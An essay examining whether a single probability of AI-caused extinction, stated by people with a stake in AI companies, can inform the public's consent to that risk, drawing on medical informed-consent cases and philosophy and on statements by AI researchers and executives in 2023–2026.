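# Can a Single Probability from an Interested Party Inform Consent to Catastrophic Risk?

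## The figures in public circulation and the question they raise

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, though the exact event varies by speaker. AI researchers traded such figures for years, and the press took up the term in 2023, when several prominent scientists began to warn of the risk in public. In September 2026, one figure from a senior employee of a leading AI company reached an audience far beyond the field. The people who heard it would be among those who died if AI caused human extinction. People disagree about whether such a number can help that audience make an informed choice to accept or refuse the risk.

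On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years working on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build AI this powerful.

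Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was correct. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to solve it. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he considered the risk from existing models low and worried about rapid advances and self-improvement, a qualification that several accounts of his post left out.

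Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with the 6.1 million views that a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI had drawn in May 2024. Lichtenberg warns against reading too much into the comparison, since repetition alone can make a belief seem plausible, and it amplifies true warnings as readily as false ones. The size of the audience therefore has no bearing on whether Hubinger's figure is right, but it matters to consent because many people were now hearing a probability for their own deaths for the first time.

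Figures from the heads of AI companies range from above zero for Sam Altman of OpenAI, as listed by Shendruk (2026) in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, to the 25% that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave in 2025. Such numbers mostly reach the public as headline figures, meaning single probabilities without their derivation, range or conditions. They also come from interested parties, meaning people or bodies that gain or lose by how the audience judges the risk. Anthropic's staff fit this description because the company was preparing in September to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Calling someone an interested party does not accuse them of dishonesty, and some parties have a larger interest than others. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had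 left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, but he still held equity in OpenAI.

### Three things a probability can be

A percentage looks the same on the page whether someone counted it, computed it or felt it.

An insurer estimates the chance that a driver will have an accident from the measured frequency of accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They allow that the estimate might shift by, say, 20% depending on which past data the insurer chooses, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance.

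Weather forecasters compute a 70% chance of rain using a tested model based on the physics of the atmosphere and a long record of observations. Anyone can check whether rain fell on about seven in ten of the days that got that forecast. A model can sometimes give odds for events that nobody has witnessed, so the fact that extinction has never happened does not by itself rule out calculating its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts changes with their energy, which lets them extrapolate to one large enough to cause a global catastrophe. The extrapolation works because the system is purely physical and its regularities hold.

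The remaining kind of probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a number. Someone who says she is 80% sure that her brother will be late for dinner has neither kept a tally nor built a model. Her number still has a meaning, and one way to pin it down is to offer her a choice of lottery tickets. One ticket pays $100 if the brother is late. The other pays $100 if a ten-sided die lands on any number from 1 to 8. If she does not care which ticket she gets, her credence is 80%. Hubinger's figure can be read in the same spirit: extinction within a decade seems to him more likely than a 1 on a single roll of that die. (The prize has to stay imaginary in his case, as no one would be left to collect it.)

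The AI figures are credences, because nobody has data on AI-caused extinctions or a tested model of how AI technology and the institutions that govern it will develop. Critics and forecasters largely agree on this. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, calls the figures "subjective credences". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

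Shendruk describes p(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign" and concludes that it is meaningless. That seems too quick, because a credence can be well or badly informed, and an experienced doctor's guess about an unusual patient is a credence too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more carefully that a subjective probability is only as good as the observations or theory behind it, and that giving one only spares the forecaster from having to explain them. A forecaster might offer a good track record instead of an explanation, but a record of calling elections correctly gives nobody a reason to believe the same person about an alien landing. We also can't wait to see which forecasters are right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts was to fix an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, but Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that this is not wholly satisfactory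 when the prediction is the death of all humans.

A lay audience will have trouble noticing any of this. Most percentages people see in daily life come from a count or a model, so people tend to trust a number more than a verbal estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the resulting gap in understanding. A p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand within an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear it much as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

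Deep uncertainty is a state in which informed people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. Extinction by AI meets all three criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record on geopolitical questions, estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report medians of 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Individual estimates differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. The tournament participants' written reasons contained little quantitative modelling and a good deal of speculation, for instance about an AI that lowers global temperatures to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes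 out humanity. Some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

The tournament offers some evidence that further argument would not settle the experts' disagreement, since its organisers paid participants for persuading one another and few of them changed their minds. But it was only one exercise, and AI has changed a great deal since 2022.

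### The argument, and the case against it

Coxon's phrase about gambling with other people's lives is a complaint about consent, and ordinary readers took it up in those terms. Under an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, one commenter wrote that they did not remember humanity voting for the erasure of its own species. Companies have not formally asked the public for permission. But suppose that they did, and that the public had a headline figure to go on. There is an argument that this would not be enough:

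1. Consent to a risk is informed only if someone discloses its material facts to the people who consent, and they understand them.
2. A headline figure omits material facts about the event, the evidence and the uncertainty.
3. The speaker's interest stops hearers from trusting the figure to make up for what it omits.
4. So the figure alone cannot inform consent.

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, after learning and understanding what matters to the decision. A material fact is one that a reasonable person in that position would want to weigh before deciding.

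*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports probabilities from 241 AI models, each with a 90% interval, a brief explanation and the most likely cause. Hubinger's "more than 10%" came with none of these details apart from the remarks about superintelligence. It did have a time limit, which Shendruk quotes correctly as "within the next decade". A few lines later, however, Shendruk restates the figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four, perhaps by confusion with Coxon, who had written of the end of the decade. If a critic of the number can get its time limit wrong, casual readers probably do so more often. Forlini similarly complains that Coxon's post offered no proof and no specific examples that the public or regulators could act on.

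Step 3 is included because people often make decisions without knowing the details. When a surgeon says an operation is safe, the patient may learn almost nothing about the evidence, and relies on the surgeon to know it and have no reason to distort it. Shendruk thinks p(doom) figures work the same way, with the speaker's reputation substituting for data. That reputation supports the figure less if the hearer has reason to suspect the speaker's motives. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested after the September posts that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing".

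The conclusion does not imply that the risk is small, or that Hubinger should have kept his estimate to himself, as Gold would have preferred. Because it concerns the figure alone, someone who accepts all four steps can still hold that the same figure would be useful alongside more information.

Each of the first three steps has opponents. Defenders of the numbers can object to step 2 that a phrase like "a serious risk" leaves out even more than a figure does. One person may take the phrase to mean one chance in a thousand and another one in three, whereas "more than 10%" rules out both one in a thousand and one in a million. Numbers also let people calculate expected deaths. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million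 lives in expectation. By the same calculation, a 10% risk means over 800 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million. Both are terrible, but a society might accept very different sacrifices to avoid them. For such reasons, *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats even subjective expert estimates as important inputs to policy.

Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He says he had resisted the subject because he feared what it would require of him. If he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, could he look his infant grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it? The number makes that question pressing, but Gowers turned to the arguments to find out whether he should believe anything like it.

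One objection to step 3 is that a builder's admission of danger is strong evidence, because manufacturers usually have reason to play down the hazards of what they make. The Next Web concedes that Hubinger's figure is not a measurement, but considers it important that the person whose job is to work on the problem was willing to state it in his own name. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* draws on several months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, whom its reporters found increasingly frightened. It argues that ignoring these people would be reckless, since they see models that the public does not. The article also reports the rival view that the companies advertise danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Even if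 that view is wrong, the admission is much better evidence that insiders are afraid than that the chance is 10% rather than 3%.

The remaining objection is to step 1. People consent to poorly known risks every day. They marry, emigrate, take up motorcycling and volunteer for the first human trial of a drug, and hardly any of them could state the odds or describe the evidence. If informed consent required a full account of the event, the evidence and the uncertainty, adults would rarely give it. A defender of step 1 can answer that the drug trial volunteer learns the crucial fact that nobody yet knows the odds, while someone told only "more than 10%" may not learn this. Whether this answer succeeds depends on how much a person has to know before agreeing to a risk, and on who has to tell them.

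## What informed consent requires someone to be told

Courts and philosophers have worked out how much a person must know before agreeing to a risk, and who must tell them, mostly in medical cases. The resulting rules bind doctors and researchers but not AI companies. Still, a patient facing surgery is in much the same position as someone who hears a p(doom). Both have their lives at stake and depend on people who know more than they do and often want them to say yes.

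### The parts of consent

Writers on the subject usually break informed consent into five parts: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the act of consenting. A competent person is able to make the decision. Disclosure is what the other side tells her, and understanding is what she takes in. She acts voluntarily if nobody forces or manipulates her. Faden and Beauchamp suggest in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986) that the literature may agree on this list more than on anything else.

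They think consent requires more than compliance, and they call it authorisation. A patient can go along with a doctor's orders, as a child submits to a school principal's spanking, without giving anyone permission. To authorise a treatment, he has to use his own right to decide, give the doctor the authority to proceed, and accept some responsibility for what follows. Very little that the public has done about AI would count as authorisation. Someone who uses a chatbot, or who reads a p(doom) estimate and moves on, has not authorised anybody to build superintelligence.

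"Informed consent" can also mean consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. This can occur without personal authorisation, and vice versa. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, nineteen-year-old Carol decides, after years of thought, to give a kidney to her twin sister, but their state doesn't allow anyone under 21 to consent to surgery. Carol has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. A patient who signs a form without reading it has satisfied the rules without personally authorising the treatment. Coxon's complaint about gambling with lives concerns personal authorisation, so a paragraph in a chatbot's terms of service would not resolve it.

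Step 1 of the argument makes disclosure a condition of informed consent, but Faden and Beauchamp deny that it is one. On their account, a person needs to have the facts, wherever she got them. A doctor about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give informed consent without anyone telling her anything. So step 1 should require that people either learn the material facts from someone or already know them. This change makes little difference to the general public, who don't already know the material facts about superintelligence, but it does mean that a newspaper or a critic could supply what a company leaves out.

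The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* sets out a longer list, by Beauchamp and James Childress, which adds a recommendation to what a professional provides. A surgeon who quotes a 10% risk will usually also say whether she advises the operation. A headline figure contains no advice, so hearers have to guess what the speaker would advise, perhaps from the fact that the speaker still works at the company.

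### Three tests of what to disclose

In 1958 a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk developed severe pain between his shoulder blades, and a surgeon recommended an operation on his spine. The surgeon did not mention that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When the patient's mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon said it was no more serious than any other. A day after the operation the patient fell out of bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. The surgeon later testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad practice because it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed.

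Most American courts that had dealt with such cases required doctors to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit rejected this test and sent the young man's case back for a new trial. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to tell patients. They feared that courts would mistake silence for a custom of staying silent, and that medical witnesses would present their own opinions as the practice of the profession. They also objected that the test lets the doctor make a decision that belongs to the patient.

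If the test were whether a disclosure follows the field's customs, AI companies could pass it by giving a bare percentage, because that is how people in the field customarily state their p(doom).

The D.C. Circuit replaced custom with the judgement of a reasonable patient, which is also the standard step 1 uses to decide whether a fact is material. The doctor must explain the dangers of the treatment, the alternatives, and what will probably happen without treatment. But the court refused to require "full" disclosure, since no doctor can discuss every remote risk, and it excused doctors from repeating what patients already know. These limits partly answer the objection that hardly any everyday choice would count as informed.

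It would be better still for patients if doctors had to disclose whatever each particular patient would find important. The D.C. Circuit thought this unfair to doctors, who cannot know what every patient is thinking. Later courts adopted a limited version. In the Australian case of *Rogers v Whitaker*, an operation could have blinded the patient's only good eye, so the risk mattered more to her than it would have to most people. Since the UK Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015, doctors in Britain have had to disclose both what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant and anything they know, or should know, would matter to that particular patient.

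The part about the particular patient is hard to apply to a whole population. A dying woman who hopes that AI will find a cure might accept a risk that the parents of a newborn would refuse, and they would ask different questions before deciding. One public statement cannot be tailored to all of them, so the reasonable person is the only workable standard for a warning addressed to everyone.

### A bare 10% in the delivery room

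The British case concerned a risk of about 10%. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and in 9% to 10% of their deliveries the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. Montgomery's obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that women who knew of the danger would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulder stuck, he was short of oxygen for 12 minutes, and he was born with cerebral palsy. The Scottish courts found for the health board, partly because other doctors would also not have mentioned the risk, but the UK Supreme Court reversed their decision.

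Suppose the obstetrician had said only "there is a 10% risk". According to the judgment, when a diabetic mother's baby gets stuck during birth, the chance of a nerve injury to the baby's arm is about 0.2%, and the chance that a squeezed umbilical cord leads to cerebral palsy or death is below 0.1%. So if 10,000 women like Mrs Montgomery gave birth vaginally, as many as 1,000 babies would get stuck, about two would suffer the nerve injury, and fewer than one on average would die or have cerebral palsy. A woman who took the 10% for the risk of death or cerebral palsy would overestimate that risk at least a thousandfold.

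She would be no better off with only the smaller figure. The lower courts concentrated on the tiny risk of grave injury, but the emergency is itself frightening and dangerous for the mother. Staff may have to push the baby back into the womb or cut through the joint at the front of her pelvis. By contrast, a planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby. That comparison probably matters more to the decision than any of the percentages, and the 10% figure leaves it out.

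The UK Supreme Court concluded that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on the nature of the harm, its effect on the patient's life, how important the benefits are to her, and the alternatives and their risks. A p(doom) alone gives only a probability and perhaps names the harm as extinction. A reasonable person would also want to know what society stands to gain by running the risk, and what would happen if the companies slowed down or stopped.

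Under the same test, though, people should be told about the risk of extinction whether the disputed probability is 10% or 0.38%. The D.C. Circuit held that even a very small chance of death may well be significant, and it left a jury to decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis needed disclosing. A reasonable person would surely want to hear about a 0.38% chance that everyone dies, although the size of the risk still matters for deciding what to do about it.

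In Mrs Montgomery's case, the obstetrician also relied on a single figure without its range. Because Mrs Montgomery was small, the obstetrician would have offered her a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. A scan suggested 3.9. Such estimates can be out by 10% in either direction, so the weight could have been anything from about 3.5 to 4.3 kilograms. The obstetrician knew this but disregarded it, explaining that she would otherwise be operating on virtually all diabetics. She had also estimated the weight at 38 weeks, although she planned to induce labour five days later, when the estimate would have been above 4 kilograms. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. Had the obstetrician allowed for the margin of error and used the right date, the same scan would have given her reason to offer a caesarean.

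### How much a person has to understand

Step 1 requires people to understand the material facts, not just receive them, and patients often don't understand them. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. Of these patients, 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proved the treatment being tested to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. 64% did not identify that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent requires people to understand everything that researchers ought to tell them, much medical research goes ahead without valid consent.

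One response is to expect less of consent. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) argues that consent provides only limited justification for what people do to one another, because it is a propositional attitude, meaning that a person consents to an act under some description of it. Agreeing to one description does not mean agreeing to another, even if both are true of the same act. A patient who agrees to "a blood test" has not thereby agreed to "a test for an inherited disease". Likewise, a voter who accepted "a 10% risk from advanced AI" might recoil from "a one in ten chance that my daughter never grows up". Since no disclosure can cover every description that might matter, complete consent is impossible in surgery as well as in AI. In *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, Wilson (2007) accepts that O'Neill has found a serious problem but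 finds her solution, a more modest view of what consent procedures are for, inadequate.

In later work with Neil Manson, O'Neill treated consent as a form of communication, which succeeds only if one side understands what the other is trying to convey. They added that openness has some value even when communication fails, because a patient who understands little may still reasonably infer that the doctor is not trying to hide anything. The Next Web gave Hubinger similar credit for stating his figure in his own name. His openness is a reason to think better of him, but it does not necessarily help readers understand the risk.

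Millum and Bromwich distinguish what a person must be told from what he must understand. In their view, a person giving consent needs to understand only that someone is asking for it, how to give or refuse it, and what act he would be permitting, so he can validly consent to an injection without understanding its risks. But the person asking must disclose any fact she knows if she has reason to think it relevant to his decision and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. If she withholds such a fact, she takes control of a decision that belongs to him. Their example is a consent form that describes headaches after a spinal tap as rare and trivial, when up to a third of patients get them.

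On this view, step 1 would require that people be told the risks, but not that they understand them. But Millum and Bromwich add a duty of care that grows with the stakes. In their example, a man called Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of a brain implant he would receive. Billy may know enough to give valid consent, but it may still be wrong to enrol him. If a brain implant is serious enough that researchers should make sure Billy has understood, so is a risk of extinction.

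Tom Dougherty requires more understanding for consent than Millum and Bromwich do. His *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) describes a refugee trapped in a shelter partly destroyed by mortar fire. A medic can pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysing him. She can wait for engineers to free him safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills him. Or she can prop up the roof with a beam that will crush his foot. They share no language, so she can only mime moving him, and he gives a thumbs-up. He understands what she proposes to do, and she has conveyed all she can. Yet it is hard to believe that his gesture permits her to take a 50% risk of paralysing him, because he does not know about the danger or the other options. If she moves him, she has to justify it by what is best for him.

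Dougherty concludes that valid consent requires understanding the major risks and benefits and the main alternatives. People can consent without knowing much of the detail, so long as they know roughly how large the risks are and take responsibility for not knowing more. A patient who can't follow the explanation of a side effect can still consent to the risk if she knows that the side effect is likely but minor.

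Dougherty's account may offer the best defence of p(doom) figures. Ordinary people do not have to follow the technical arguments about alignment, and "more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" states both how likely the disaster is and how bad. But they need to know the rough size of the risk, and one person's credence does not give them that knowledge when other informed people put the chance far below 1% or close to certainty. The figure also leaves them as uninformed about their alternatives as the refugee was, and he would have been little better off if the medic had managed to convey only "50%".

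Dougherty also criticises Millum and Bromwich for basing the duty to disclose on the need to avoid controlling people. A professor who lazily writes a misleading course description is not trying to control anyone, yet students who choose the course because of it have a fair complaint. This criticism seems right, and it applies to AI. A probability can be reported without its conditions because a post has to be short or a journalist has to cut a paragraph. The audience is then as badly placed to decide as if someone had hidden the conditions on purpose.

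### Volunteers for an untried drug

When researchers first test a new drug in people, they may have results from animals, but they have no record of how often it harms humans. If informed consent required a known probability, nobody could validly volunteer for these trials. Most people think volunteers can validly consent, which makes these trials the hardest test of step 1.

Millum and Bromwich compare two imaginary trials of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows about A and B, and nobody knows about C or D. She tells the volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be risks nobody knows of. In the second, the researcher also knows about C but tells the volunteer the same thing. Both volunteers have the same information, but only the first has given valid consent, because the first researcher held nothing back. Dougherty makes a similar comparison with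 radium enemas. A researcher who gave one in 1900 could not have warned the patient that radioactivity was dangerous, but a researcher who gave one in 2000 without mentioning the danger would have no excuse.

Informed consent therefore does not require a known probability. Step 1 still holds, because it requires only the material facts. But a volunteer's willingness to accept an unknown risk is not enough to make consent valid, and other things have to make up for the missing probability.

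When data on a risk are missing, the researchers tell the volunteer so. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* (2025) describes clearly communicating a trial's risks, uncertainties and measures for preventing harm as a core obligation of informed consent. If a researcher with no data told volunteers that the chance of serious harm was 10%, because that was how she felt about the drug, they would naturally assume that the figure came from counting cases. In that respect they would be worse informed than volunteers who heard no number.

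An independent committee has also reviewed the trial. A volunteer cannot assess the toxicology himself, but he can rely to some extent on people who have examined the plans and do not stand to profit from the drug. Millum and Bromwich report that the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan goes further, saying that a participant needs only a basic description of what he will undergo if a proper independent assessment finds that the direct benefits to him compare well with the risks. Healthy volunteers for an untried drug fall outside this rule, since they bear the risk without any medical benefit. A committee's approval leaves them less to work out on their own, but they still have to decide whether to take part.

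The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for medical research, requires researchers to tell volunteers about their funding and any conflicts of interest. They must also tell volunteers that they may decline to take part, or withdraw at any time without reprisal. The right to withdraw is especially valuable when the odds are unknown, because volunteers can act on what they learn along the way. A volunteer who feels ill after the first dose, or hears that someone else did, can turn down the second.

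A headline figure alone provides none of this information. Someone who hears "more than 10%" does not learn, for instance, whether anyone without a stake has examined the basis for that figure. Geoffrey Hinton's remark about wild guesses was closer to what researchers tell participants in a good trial, and many listeners probably found it more informative than his estimate.

The comparison with drug trials also supports publishing such figures. Suppose a drug company's chief safety scientist privately believed that a trial had more than a 10% chance of killing the volunteers. Her estimate might rest on weak evidence, but she would know that she held it, it would be clearly relevant, and any volunteer would expect to hear about it. By Millum and Bromwich's criteria, the company could not obtain valid consent without disclosing it. If an AI company ever asked the public for permission, it would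 likewise have to disclose that the head of its alignment science team held such a view. Keeping these numbers private, as Gold would prefer, would leave the public in the same position as the volunteer who never heard about risk C.

### When everyone is in the trial

The mathematician Olle Häggström opens his essay *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with his two closest relatives when a bridge starts to lift ahead of them. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström contrasts the driver, who at least asked, with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk.

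A taxi driver can ask everyone in his car for consent, but it is much less clear how anyone could ask humanity. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examines attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land use planning and business management. He argues that they fail because the concept does not suit situations in which someone deals with affected people as a group. If one patient refuses treatment, a doctor can still treat the next, but the builders of a dam cannot flood a valley for only those residents who agreed.

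Häggström sets out the resulting dilemma. If everyone affected has a veto, a single refusal will stop any project that affects many people, and much of the technological progress that has made societies rich could never have happened. If people have no veto, some will bear the risk without having consented. Hansson would not call the second arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

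Häggström cites Varelius (2008) for another general discussion of this problem, and Wong (2016) for a discussion of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. He considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to releasing superhuman AI, since both could have enormous effects on virtually everyone. The analogy works well for refusal, because objecting to either one would not protect the objector. A country that objected to someone else's plan to dim the sunlight would still have its own sunlight dimmed, and a person who objected to superintelligence would still die in an extinction it caused.

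Häggström accepts that the medical notion of informed consent does not fit such cases, but he argues that the companies still need democratic consent. This would require elections with the risks of AI at the centre of the campaigns, and voters who were well informed about those risks. In August 2025 he saw neither. He adds that the companies would need a mandate even if they avoided catastrophe, because success would probably transform every part of society and throw the labour market into turmoil.

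This is a more workable standard than unanimous agreement, and societies already accept motorways and power stations in roughly this way. But people who lose the vote still bear a risk they rejected. The voters of one country also can't consent for the rest of the world, and Häggström does not say whose elections would count. Voters would still need information, just as patients do, and an electorate told only "10%" would be no better prepared to decide than a patient told only that.

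Consent to the risk from AI can thus fail either because people lack the facts or because they are unable to refuse. The young man in *Canterbury* could have refused his operation, but he did not know about the danger. In another of Dougherty's examples, an officer threatens an innocent man with prison unless he joins a research study. His consent would be invalid even if he knew every detail of the study. The question of whether a headline figure can inform consent concerns only the missing facts. Better information about AI would not by itself enable anyone to refuse the risk.

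The facts matter even to people who have no veto, because they can still object, and an objection can count even when the person knows too little to consent. Dougherty thinks that if the trapped refugee had given a thumbs-down, the medic would have found it harder to justify moving him, although the refugee knew too little for his thumbs-up to count as permission. *Contentment is not consent*, an article on the liberty of disabled people, relies on the same difference between objecting and consenting. So if someone who has been told only "more than 10%" says no, that objection deserves some weight, even though a yes would not have been informed consent.

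## What event, over what period, on what condition

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton defended his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction by comparing AI to a car. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang", 2026) reports that he told the Guardian you would not get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning. The comparison persuades because listeners assume something it leaves unstated, that the car would overturn on this trip with them inside. If the 10% covered the twenty years before the car was scrapped, most people would accept a short ride.

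Someone who hears a p(doom) needs to know what event it refers to, over what period, and whether it assumes that the companies carry on as they are. Without these details, the number isn't a claim, and two people can accept it while agreeing to different things.

### What the speakers said

Dario Amodei gave his best-known figure at a conference in Washington in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and of them going "really, really well" at 75%. The two figures add up to 100%, so a future in which AI puts millions out of work but kills nobody has to count as one or the other.

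Elon Musk told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". He was raising billions for his AI company, xAI, at the time, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI*. A few months later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was "only 20 percent chance of annihilation" (Musk Wiki, *Joe Rogan #2281*). He gave a period of five to ten years in another answer, to Senator Ted Cruz, which the columnist Damian Reilly quotes. Going bad and annihilation can be equally likely only if every bad outcome is annihilation. Musk may believe something close to this, since he told Rogan that the result would be "either super awesome or super bad".

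Sam Altman's best-known remark on extinction gives no probability. According to the newsletter Obsolete, which collects technology executives' statements on the subject, when asked in January 2023 for his worst case, he answered "Lights out for all of us". Later that year he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. The two remarks are compatible because a person can describe a worst case and still think it unlikely.

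Lex Fridman asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, how likely human civilisation is to destroy itself (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Hassabis declined to give a number because it would imply a precision that does not exist. The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war would have counted.

When CBS asked Hinton in 2023 for the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed, put them between "naught percent and 100 percent", and then settled on "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). By September 2026 he was telling the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable, though he said nobody knew how to make a proper estimate. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) adds that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away but now thought it might be ten years away or less.

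Evan Hubinger's post, which Maxwell (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, is the most specific.

| Speaker and date | Words | Question | Event | Period | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | His p(doom) | Not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Axios |
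| Musk, October 2024 | "10 to 20 per cent, that it goes bad" | Not reported | Not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Reilly |
| Musk, 2025 | "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent" | How likely killer robots are to annihilate humanity | Annihilation | Five to ten years | Not stated | Reilly |
| Altman, January 2023 | "Lights out for all of us" | His worst case for AI | Extinction, by implication | Not stated | The worst case | Obsolete |
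| Hassabis, July 2025 | "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible" | How likely civilisation is to destroy itself | Self-destruction of civilisation | Not stated | Not stated | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is not unreasonable (in translation) | Not reported | Extinction | Perhaps ten years or less | Not stated | 凤凰网 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | None; he was replying to Coxon | AI killing all humans | Ten years | Not stated | Maxwell |

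Even Hubinger's wording is ambiguous. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that he thought "it" was above 10%. Taken literally, "it" might mean the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, though nearly all readers took it to mean the chance that AI will kill everyone.

The word "doom" covers several events. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future but may go on living, perhaps in comfort. Each outcome needs its own argument. Human populations are scattered and can adapt, so showing that AI could cause a financial collapse or a regional war does not show that it would kill everyone.

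The choice of event can change one person's answer a great deal. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. A journalist could quote either number as his p(doom). Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns readers to compare such figures carefully, because the definitions, periods and conditions vary.

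### How the figures change in retelling

Reporters often supply what the speaker left out. Axios explained in the same article that p(doom) is the probability of things going wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, inserted "i.e., our existence" into her account of what Amodei thought might go badly. By October 2026, thirteen months after Amodei's "really, really badly", Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, described Amodei's p(doom) as "the probability that AI destroys humanity" and put it at 10% to 25%.

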